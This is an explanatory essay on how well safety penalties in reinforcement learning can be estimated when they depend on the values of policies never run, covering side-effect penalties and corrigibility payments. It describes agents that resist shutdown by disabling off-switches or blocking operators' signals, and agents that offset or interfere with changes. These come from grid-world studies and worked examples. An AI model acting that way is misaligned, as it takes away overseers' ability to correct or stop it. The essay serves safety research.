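# How reliably can safety penalties that depend on the value of unrun policies be estimated?

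## What is the value of a policy that is never run, and why would a safety penalty need it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Its designers usually write the reward for one task, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. Effects they leave out don't change the reward, so an agent rewarded only for speed has no reason to steer around a vase. Rewarding an agent for finishing a task also gives it a reason to keep people from switching it off partway through.

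One family of remedies subtracts a penalty from the reward. Many of these penalties depend on what would happen under a course of action the agent does not take, such as doing nothing, pursuing another goal, or refusing a correction from its operators. Nobody can observe that outcome, so these penalties, which are meant to keep the agent safe, have to rely on an estimate of it. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied such estimates for decades, mostly for medicine, advertising and robotics.

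### A robot, a parcel and a rack of jars

Suppose a robot stands at the door of a workshop with a parcel to deliver to the bench. Its situation at any moment is its state, and at each time step it picks one action. It can cut through a narrow gap and reach the bench in one step, go round by the aisle and reach it in two, or wait. It earns a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing for anything else.

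A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go round" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the door". The usual way to compare policies is to add up the rewards and count later ones for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected total,

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

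With γ = 0.9, cutting through is worth 10, and going round is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The Q-function, written Q^π(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and following π from then on. If the robot waits for one step and then goes round, it collects 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so 8.1 is the Q-value of waiting at the door under the policy of going round. That policy would never wait, but penalties often use a Q-function because it assigns a number to every action, including those the policy avoids.

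A rack of glass jars now stands beside the gap. The robot brushes against the rack whenever it cuts through, and some jars break. The reward does not depend on the jars, so cutting through still scores higher, 10 to 9.

### Task reward minus a penalty

The designers could add a rule about jars. Then they would need one about paint, and one about cables, and they would still miss something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a criterion that does without such a list. They also wanted to avoid a flat ban on irreversible changes, because an agent with the job of making an omelette has to break eggs. Their solution has a general form that most later proposals share:

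score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)

R is the task reward, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against it. Only a big enough gain on the task can justify a big change to the world.

Measuring change from the starting state would penalise the agent for everything that other people and natural processes do in the meantime. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's situation with the one that would have come about if it had done nothing, either from the start or in place of its latest action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also compares with doing nothing, but it measures the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a "do nothing" action only to calculate the penalty, and the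 agent cannot take that action. Corrigible here means having no incentive to resist shutdown or correction by authorised people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims for the same property by changing the reward instead of adding a penalty. Whether or not the agent accepts an update to its goals, it receives the reward it would have received by refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts. An agent that behaves as intended therefore always accepts, so its reward always depends on the value of refusing, which it never does.

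The robot's penalty can work in the same way. Suppose the robot could also spend the day carrying jars from the rack to the window for an auxiliary reward, which is used only for measurement. If it waits at the door and then starts carrying jars, it can expect a total auxiliary reward of 20. If it cuts through first, a few jars are gone and the total falls to 18.5. If it goes round first, the total stays at 20, assuming the robot's position makes no difference to the jar job. The penalty is the absolute difference from the total after waiting. With λ = 1, cutting through now scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and going round scores 9, so the robot goes round.

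Nobody had to write a rule against breaking jars. But the decision now depends on 20 and 18.5, the values of a jar-carrying policy that the robot never runs because its job is to deliver parcels.

### Run it, simulate it, or infer it

The direct way to find a policy's value is to run it. We could have the robot carry jars for many days, add up each day's discounted rewards and take the average. This needs almost no theory of how the workshop works, but it takes the robot off the parcels. There are also some policies that nobody should run, such as one that makes an agent refuse shutdown. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reasons for not running a policy: it may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

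A good simulator avoids all this. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcome of doing nothing, and they left the version without a model to future work. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a penalty's design, but it means the penalties were shown to work only when the outcome of doing nothing was known exactly. Outside a grid world, the simulator is itself an estimate. According to the survey *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), simulated users of a recommendation system greatly reduce random error in an evaluation but introduce systematic error wherever they behave differently from real users.

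The remaining option is to infer the value from records of other behaviour, which is called off-policy evaluation (OPE). Li (2021), in *Estimating Long-term Rewards by Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, informally describes the task as estimating how good a policy is "without actually running it". The behaviour policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. For example, a hospital might have ten years of records of its doctors' prescribing (the behaviour policy) and want to know how patients would have fared under a new prescribing rule (the target policy).

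The hospital's problem is easier than the robot's in one respect, because the hospital needs only a single number, the average outcome over all its patients. Jiang and Li remark that estimating such an average is somewhat easier than estimating the whole value function, which gives a value for every state. A penalty needs the value function because it compares two actions in the agent's current state at each step. An estimate that is right on average over the whole workshop can still be badly wrong in the doorway with the jars.

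### Coverage, bias and variance

Records help only if they contain states and actions that the target policy would reach, and the extent to which they do is called coverage. Suppose the robot has 10,000 recorded decisions at the door and went round in 99 cases out of 100. Then about 100 records show what cutting through does to the jars. If the robot had always gone round, there would be no such records. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states that the data hold no information about places the behaviour policy never goes, and that no algorithm can reliably improve matters there without further assumptions.

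*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest measure of coverage as the largest ratio between how often a state and action occur under the target policy and how often they occur in the data. For a policy that always cuts through, the ratio at the door is 1/0.01 = 100. The paper's own analysis uses a more refined measure, C, and applies when the Q-function is a weighted sum of known features. For large enough n, where n is the number of records, the main term of the paper's error bound is proportional to √(C/n). On that scaling, 10,000 records with C = 100 give the same bound as 100 records with C = 1.

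*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed data from the target policy with data from a policy built to be very different, in varying proportions. Most of the methods tested got worse as the share of target-policy data fell towards zero.

A well-behaved agent does not produce the records that a safety penalty needs. Once the robot reliably goes round, it stops learning what happens in the gap. Similarly, an agent that always accepts corrections has no refusals in its history. Turner and colleagues did not face this problem in their grid worlds because their agents explored at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 training episodes. This exploration was harmless because the crates they could push into corners were simulated.

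Even with good coverage, an estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. If we collected many datasets of the same size and computed the estimate from each, bias would be the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and variance would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Jiang and Li classify the main methods by these two kinds of error. Fitting a model to the records keeps the variance low but can leave a bias that is hard to quantify, because we generally can't tell from the data how badly the chosen family of models fits reality. Reweighting the recorded outcomes by how much more likely they are under the target policy than under the policy that produced them removes the bias, but the variance can be so large that the estimate is useless when the horizon, the number of decisions that count, is long.

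### How a four per cent error breaks the jars

In the door example, suppose the designers don't know the 18.5 and have to estimate it from records, while the other numbers are exact. Their estimate is 19.2, which is too high by 0.7, or just under 4%. Most people who evaluate policies professionally would be delighted with an error that small.

| Action | Task value | Jar-job value afterwards | Penalty | Score at λ = 1 |
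|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 9 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Cut through (true) | 10 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Cut through (estimated) | 10 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

The robot cuts through and breaks the jars.

The trouble comes from the subtraction. The penalty is a small difference between two large values, so an error of four per cent in one of the values becomes an error of 47 per cent in the penalty. And the choice depends on a smaller gap still. The safe route wins by only 0.5, so any overestimate between 0.5 and 2.5 reverses the decision. (Beyond 2.5, the absolute difference is large again, and the robot goes round for a bad reason.)

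Bias and variance affect the robot's choice differently. If the method has a bias of +0.7 and no scatter, the robot makes the wrong choice every time. If it has no bias and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, about 24 per cent of datasets still lead to the wrong choice, even though the estimates are right on average.

### Too small a penalty and too large a penalty

An error in the other direction makes the robot too cautious. Suppose someone has moved the rack, so cutting through now harms nothing and the true penalty is zero. An estimate of 18.8 instead of 20 produces a penalty of 1.2 and a score of 8.8 for cutting through. The robot goes round unnecessarily and loses 1 point of task value. It will lose another point tomorrow, but its owners can see that it is slow, find out why and correct the estimate. Correcting an estimate after the robot has broken the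 jars would not restore them. Turner and colleagues start from this asymmetry, arguing that correcting an agent's goal is futile if a mistake has already destroyed what the correct goal needed.

Because the penalty is an absolute difference, an error in either direction looks like an impact when the true penalty is zero. Estimating a value of 20 as 21.2 adds as much to the penalty as estimating it as 18.8. Unbiased errors in the values therefore make the average penalty too large, never too small. Doing nothing is compared with itself, so its penalty is always zero. Noise biases the agent towards inaction on average, but still lets some harmful actions through.

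Too large a penalty can keep an agent from completing its task. Turner and colleagues varied λ, which has the same effect as multiplying every penalty. In a grid world where the short path pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, the side effect returned at small values of λ. With λ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal in any of the environments. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, removing any prospect of auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty was also exactly 1 before multiplication by λ. Success was therefore worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their default of λ = 0.67. An estimation error that inflated the scaled penalty by half would have eliminated that value.

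Raising λ to compensate for a noisy estimate thus has a drawback, because a larger weight also multiplies every false alarm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, work out how much weight a penalty of this type needs. Let B be the largest advantage on the task that any action has over the baseline of doing nothing, and let κ be the smallest penalty that any harmful action incurs. Then any λ of at least B/κ keeps the agent from harmful actions. Errors in the underlying scores can shrink κ by up to twice their total size. With B = 2 and κ = 1, a weight of 2 is enough. If the errors can total 0.25, κ may fall to 0.5, and the weight has to be 4. If they can total 0.5, κ may fall to zero, and this bound no longer guarantees safety at any finite weight.

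All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which Overman and Bayati state as a condition. When inaction is harmful, overestimating the penalty can be dangerous. For example, it could make a surgical robot freeze halfway through an operation and injure the patient.

### Three ways to go wrong

A penalty can fail because it uses the wrong quantity. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The penalty measures side effects against that crash, so it ignores coffee spilled over the seats. Knowing exactly what would happen after doing nothing would not fix this. The penalty needs a better comparison, such as following the road, but they concede that it is hard to define one independently of the task.

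A penalty can use the right quantity and still fail because the data do not determine it. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, list sufficient assumptions for the simplest case, a single decision. The behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take. The recorded reward must be the reward for the recorded action, unaffected by other decisions. Given the recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. A confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome, violates this last assumption. Suppose a human operator sent the robot through the gap only on days when the rack was empty,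 and nobody recorded this. The data contain a hundred trips and no broken glass. With a million more trips of the same kind, the estimated penalty would settle very precisely on zero, even if the robot would break glass when the rack was full.

The estimate can also be too far off even when the quantity is right and the data determine it, like the 19.2 at the door. In this case, more records of the same kind reduce the scatter, but they don't remove the bias of a badly chosen model.

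These failures call for different remedies, but people are tempted to treat them all as a shortage of data. Nayebi, for instance, concludes that the challenge remaining with his design is the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. That is correct only if doing nothing is the right comparison and the available data determine the consequences of doing nothing. Even then, the requirement is demanding, because his guarantee for a single decision bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times the total error. The learning part of that error is the largest learning error over all possible histories, including those nobody has recorded.

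## Which values do penalties on side effects need?

In the workshop, the penalty compared how well the robot could carry jars after cutting through with how well it could carry them after waiting. The designer chose a measure (here, the robot's prospects on one jar job) and a baseline to compare with (here, a moment of doing nothing). The main proposals differ on both choices, and each choice requires the values of different policies that the agent will never follow.

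### Every state the agent could still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure side effects by the states an agent can still get to, where a state describes the whole world, jars included. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. This is an ordinary value. It is what the best policy for reaching y would earn if arrival paid 1 and nothing else paid anything. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that no policy can reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss over all states:

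d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the agent's state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. Once the robot has broken a jar, every state in which that jar is whole has a reachability of 0 and adds to the penalty.

A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state is the same after one broken jar as after a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tried this penalty in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner permanently. Pushing it to the right leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the original arrangement. The simpler penalty is at its maximum in both cases, so the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box. The relative reachability penalty is larger for wedging the box, because that makes more states unreachable,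 and with this penalty the agent pushed the box to the right.

The penalty is hard to compute because it needs so many values. For every state in the world, it needs the value of the best policy for reaching that state, once from the agent's state and once from the baseline. A world of 1,000 states has a million pairs of starting and target states, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is not tractable beyond grid worlds.

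Their agents built the table of reachabilities from moves they had already made, and began by assuming that no state leads to any other. If an agent has never found a way to some state, that state counts as unreachable both before and after an action, so the agent is not penalized for destroying the way there. This probably did little harm in tiny worlds explored for thousands of episodes, but in a large world the penalty would leave out every option the agent had not yet discovered.

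### Other goals, pursued as well as possible

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues define it in three lines, where "no-op" is the action of doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of action a under the best policy for auxiliary reward i. Each auxiliary reward contributes two values, and both depend on a policy that the agent doesn't run.

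This is harder than the hospital's problem in one respect, because the hospital already knows which prescribing rule it wants to evaluate, while the agent has to find the best policy for each auxiliary reward and estimate its value at the same time. It does both from experience it gathers while doing other things. Turner and colleagues use Q-learning. After each move, the agent resets its estimate for the action it took to the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate available in the next state. A single move can update the estimates for all the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges to the exact one if the world is finite and the agent keeps trying every action in every state without limit, which in the workshop would include driving through the gap again and again.

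Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. The robot's penalty of 1.5 becomes 1.5/20 = 0.075, and λ would now have to exceed 13.3 for going round to score higher. The division also cancels errors that scale every auxiliary value equally, so the fraction stays the same if the learning process inflates them all by ten per cent. An error in only one of the two values is as harmful as before.

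Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and counts only losses. AUP also counts gains, because an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown. Suppose that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them then improves its prospects on almost every auxiliary reward, but a penalty on losses alone would be zero. In a grid world with an off-switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with losses-only versions of both measures disabled the switch when the baseline was doing nothing from the start, while agents with absolute differences, which count both gains and losses, left it alone. They add that absolute differences can also stop an agent from making changes people would welcome.

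### Tasks that might come next

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that what else an agent could do matters because people may later want it to do something else in the same place. Their method treats every state as the goal of a possible next task and gives the agent a bonus for being able to reach it quickly. If the fastest route takes N steps, that task contributes γ^N to the bonus.

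A plain bonus of this kind gives the agent a reason to interfere wherever things change by themselves. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi would rule out every future task involving the dish, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the episode began. Call its state s′. Both agents set off for the goal, and the task pays only when the slower one arrives:

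Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) ]

With γ = 0.99, if the real agent is 12 steps from the goal and the reference agent is 8 steps away, the task contributes 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. If the customer would otherwise have eaten the dish, the reference agent can never reach a goal that involves it. Such a task contributes 0 whatever the real agent does, so the agent gets no reward for grabbing the dish.

The bonus depends on the value of the best policy for each future task from both s and s′. It also depends on the do-nothing policy, which has to run from the start of the episode to produce s′. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

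Krakovna and colleagues ran this method with exact values and with values learned by a small neural network. The numbers are average side effects per episode in worlds where the agent has to get past a vase, a box, or several boxes to reach some coins.

| World | No bonus | Bonus, exact values | Bonus, learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| One box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
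| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the agents with learned values used a lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99), could give up a tenth of the task reward, and trained for a tenth as long in the two-coin world. Still, one definition removed every side effect when the values were exact, but let through about a quarter of them in the two-coin world when a network estimated the values. The exact method could not run in the largest world, where one would most want it.

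### Compared with what?

The starting state is the easiest baseline to estimate because the agent has actually been in it. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes made by others, as in the sushi restaurant, which is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and AUP with this baseline in a grid world, and the agent interfered under both.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to interfere but creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is travelling along a belt towards the edge, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the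 belt, as several of the tested agents did.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline avoided both faults in the same series of tests, and it is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalise inaction or penalise one action repeatedly.

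But it treats the effects of earlier actions as part of the default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Forecasting this adds a penalty when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. One step later, the door is already open and the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to make the effort to close the door. In this case, we want the agent to offset the effect of its earlier action.

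They therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real harm. They add that many tasks have no state that marks completion, and that an agent still rewarded after finishing has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They regard offsetting as unsolved, and none of the later proposals discussed here solves it.

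The choice of baseline also changes what the agent has to estimate. An agent can learn the effect of one step of inaction by pausing occasionally. The agents in the 2020 future-task paper learned their baseline this way, with "no change" as the default prediction for states where they had never paused. Their results were similar to those from an exact model. To learn the effect of doing nothing from the start, an agent needs to stay idle for a whole episode or have a model that stays accurate for that long.

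Another objection is that doing nothing may be dangerous, as on the winding road. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing from the start doesn't help if the agent took over the wheel from a human on a motorway, because the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues partly answer this objection in the 2020 paper. They say that the baseline represents what happens by default, which they don't claim is safe, and that its purpose is to exclude outcomes the agent didn't cause. That is persuasive for a customer eating sushi, but much less so for a crash in a car that the agent is driving. They leave the choice of baseline policy to others.

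Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem that gets worse as estimates improve. In a chaotic environment, any ordinary movement eventually changes many things, including the weather. An agent that can forecast those changes will compute a large penalty for every action. If λ is high, the agent does nothing, but a λ low enough to let it act may also let it cause real damage. An agent with cruder forecasts would miss most of these changes.

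### A penalty of 1 in place of 250

The stepwise comparison can also fail when every value in it is exact. Turner and colleagues show this with an agent that will shut down for good unless it disables its off-switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. They take γ = 0.996 in their experiments, which gives

Q(disable) = 1/(1 − γ) = 250

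Q(no-op) = γ/(1 − γ) = 249

So the penalty for disabling the off-switch is 1. After division by the scale it is 0.004, and at their default λ of 0.67 the agent loses less than 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. (On a strict count the agent is still on during the step it waits, so both values are 250 and the penalty is zero.)

The problem is that Q(no-op) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then doing whatever is best for the auxiliary reward. That reward stops at shutdown, so the best choice is to disable the switch at the next step. The formula therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

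No amount of data would correct this, because 249 is the correct value of a different quantity. The penalty needs the value of a policy that keeps doing nothing until the shutdown has happened.

Turner and colleagues get closer to it with rollouts. The agent uses a model of the world to simulate two sequences, one with its action followed by no-ops and one with only no-ops, and compares the auxiliary values at the two end points. In the off-switch case, the agent is on at one end point and off at the other, so the penalty is large. The model must be able to predict several steps ahead. Lindner and colleagues point out that, with this method, an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing, because the simulation has it do nothing in mid-air. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead, which is at least a policy the agent does run.

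### AUP in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a pacing person (Damage), disabling the off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt (Offset), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

Each trial used 30 auxiliary rewards that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about crates or people. After the 4,000 episodes of random exploration, the agent trained for another 2,000, in which it usually took the action with the highest estimated value under the penalised reward but acted randomly one time in five. A run succeeded if it ended in the best available outcome, which in Correction means leaving the switch alone and never reaching the goal.

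| Agent | Perfect model? | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | no | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
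| Relative reachability | yes | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | no | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The only version that passed every test used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead. Model-free AUP, which used the one-step formula and learned only from experience, failed Correction for the reason the 249 illustrates. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and with λ that high it could not reach its goal.

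In Correction, which quantity the penalty used mattered more than how accurately it was estimated. The planning versions of AUP used the auxiliary values that model-free AUP had learned, not exact ones, and their model supplied only the consequences of actions. AUP therefore failed when it used these values in the one-step formula and succeeded when it used the same values at the end of a rollout.

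The other passes show that random goals can work surprisingly well. Five auxiliary rewards were enough in Options. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's prospects on different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving its prospects on a few goals also preserves them on many others. But estimation was very easy in this setting, which had only dozens of states and no chance events. The agent also had as many as 80,000 moves to learn from, in 4,000 random episodes of up to 20 steps.

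Even there, the discount factor γ caused difficulty. When γ was low, the auxiliary values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a heavy penalty. Performance in Options was best at γ = 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the growing amount of experience needed to learn the auxiliary values. The drop near 1 is a problem for a safety penalty because many of the effects we worry about are slow, and counting them requires a γ close to 1.

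### AUP in SafeLife

In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and small changes can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley turned it into a test for side effects, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by adding an agent that moves, creates and destroys cells, and earns rewards for tasks such as filling in a pattern. The rewards don't depend on the existing green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to a large, changing world like this.

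Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to the game SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, so giving each one a random reward would make the auxiliary values far too slow to learn. They used a single auxiliary reward instead. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game, and a neural network learned to compress each image into one number, which became the reward. For the next million steps, the agent learned to maximize this reward and trained a second network to estimate the Q-function. They then froze the Q-network and trained the agent on its real task for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

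So the agent did run the auxiliary policy for a million steps, with no penalty for anything it destroyed. This is sensible in a game, but a robot would have to spend weeks carrying jars before its first delivery, with no penalty for dropping them. Learning the auxiliary values while the agent does its real task is the off-policy problem, which Turner and colleagues leave to future work.

The side-effect score measures the difference between the green cells at the end of an episode and how those cells would have evolved without the agent, which the simulator can calculate. AUP left 28 per cent of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty on a task of filling in patterns in an easy, static world. In a world with more green cells, it left 63 per cent and earned less reward than that agent. On a task of removing red cells, it left about three quarters. It did best in a world where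 new cells appeared at random, leaving 39 per cent of the side effects and earning 111 per cent of that agent's reward.

In two of the static worlds, an agent with a cruder penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing, as one would expect with a starting-state baseline.

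Turner and colleagues tracked the auxiliary reward during training but did not compare the Q-network's estimates with true values, so we have no direct measure of how good the learned auxiliary values were. There are indirect signs that their quality mattered. Auxiliary rewards built from longer summaries of the image were harder to learn, and the agents that used them generally caused more side effects. Results were worse with more than two auxiliary rewards, the opposite of the grid-world pattern, and the paper doesn't explain why. Turner and colleagues also suspect that the penalty may have sped up learning of the task. If so, some of AUP's success may have depended little on accurate estimates of what the agent could still achieve.

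The SafeLife experiments used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counts for under 5 per cent of its face value, compared with 67 per cent at 0.996. They also used the one-step formula without rollouts, so the off-switch problem applies unchanged. The results are good evidence that AUP can reduce damage in a complicated world, but they provide little evidence about slow damage.

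### One-step expectations in place of long-run values

If long-run values are so hard to learn, a designer could stop using them. Overman and Bayati allow any scores that a set of overseers can supply and tune λ on observed losses. Nayebi keeps more of AUP's form. His agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it holds a belief b, a probability for each possible state. Let b′ be the belief it predicts after acting and hearing the human's reply. With k auxiliary functions uᵢ, each rating a state between 0 and 1, the penalty is

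(1/k) × Σᵢ | E_b[ uᵢ ] − E_b′[ uᵢ ] |

This formula requires the agent to predict the next state and rate it, but not to find a best policy or estimate a discounted future. Both the prediction and the rating are far easier to learn and check than a value over 250 steps. The penalty always lies between 0 and 1, which Nayebi's proofs rely on, and it also applies when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

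The penalty can miss considerable side effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact in the air one step later, so the penalty is zero unless one of the auxiliary functions rates falling vases badly. Averaging over beliefs can also hide effects. Suppose the agent gives the off-switch an even chance of working, and considers an action that would repair a broken switch but break a working one. The expected rating is 0.5 before and after the action, so the penalty is again zero.

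Nayebi also uses a different baseline, defining doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. The comparison is therefore with the present moment, and the agent doesn't have to predict what would happen if it did nothing. But the world can change without the agent acting. If the customer eats the sushi during that step, the change counts against the agent, which again gives it a reason to interfere.

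The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. Its guarantee for tasks of many steps requires a safety margin larger than anything the agent could gain later. Giving more weight to the top-priority safety objective can secure that margin only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2. At γ = 1/2, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. He also says that scaling the penalty to agents that work for hours is an open problem.

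A designer could restore foresight by choosing auxiliary functions that rate each state by its long-run prospects, but those ratings would themselves be long-run values and just as hard to learn. Even Nayebi's simplest example depends on a hypothetical. He rates a state 1 if the off-switch works, meaning the agent would shut down if it waited and the human told it to stop. The agent has to predict only one step ahead, but it may have to do so without ever having seen a shutdown.

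## Which values are needed to remove an agent's reason to resist correction?

A penalty on side effects can reduce an agent's reward for disabling its off-switch, but the agent still has its original incentive to do so. The delivery robot gets a reward of 9 for going round to the bench and nothing if its operators stop it on the way, so it loses 9 if they stop it. A method called utility indifference removes the incentive by giving the agent a reward exactly equal to what it loses from the correction. Calculating that reward requires knowing what the agent would have received without the correction.

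### A payment that has to be exact

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that loses by being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator. His method adjusts the AI's rewards so that, on average, it does equally well whether or not the explosives go off. In general,

payment = V(continue) − V(corrected)

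where V(continue) is the value of carrying on uncorrected and V(corrected) is the value of whatever the agent does after the correction. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, adds a payment like this whenever the operators replace an agent's reward function. If delivering parcels is worth 9 to the robot and its new job of sorting screws will be worth 6, it receives 3 at the changeover.

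A fixed reward for shutting down would not remove an agent's reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) model an agent that acts, observes whether people have pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. They prove that if the reward is too small, the agent will accept a loss on its task to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, it will do the same to get the button pressed, possibly by causing harm on purpose. The right reward also changes over time, because an agent can suddenly have more to lose from a shutdown, for example after winning the lottery.

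Suppose the operators stop the robot on half of its trips. It can block their signal to guarantee that it finishes, or behave disruptively to guarantee that they stop it. Either action reduces its reward by 0.2. If stopped, it receives only the compensatory reward, which should be 9.

| Payment | Leave the operators alone | Block the signal | Provoke a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (too low) | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
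| 9 (correct) | 9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 (too high) | 9.5 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

With a payment of 8 the robot blocks the signal, and with a payment of 10 it provokes a stop. It leaves the operators alone only if the payment is within 0.4 of the right value. That margin is what the robot loses by interfering (0.2) divided by how much interfering changes the chance of a stop (0.5). Soares and colleagues likewise note that the less an agent loses by manipulation, the closer the payment has to be to the right value. A side-effect penalty that is too large usually just makes the robot slow, but a payment that is too large or too small gives it a reason to interfere.

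Nayebi avoids this balancing by ranking the agent's objectives. The top objective gives the agent +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for either going ahead without it or switching itself off. This doesn't require estimating the value of continuing, but over many steps it is subject to the limit on the discount factor described earlier.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

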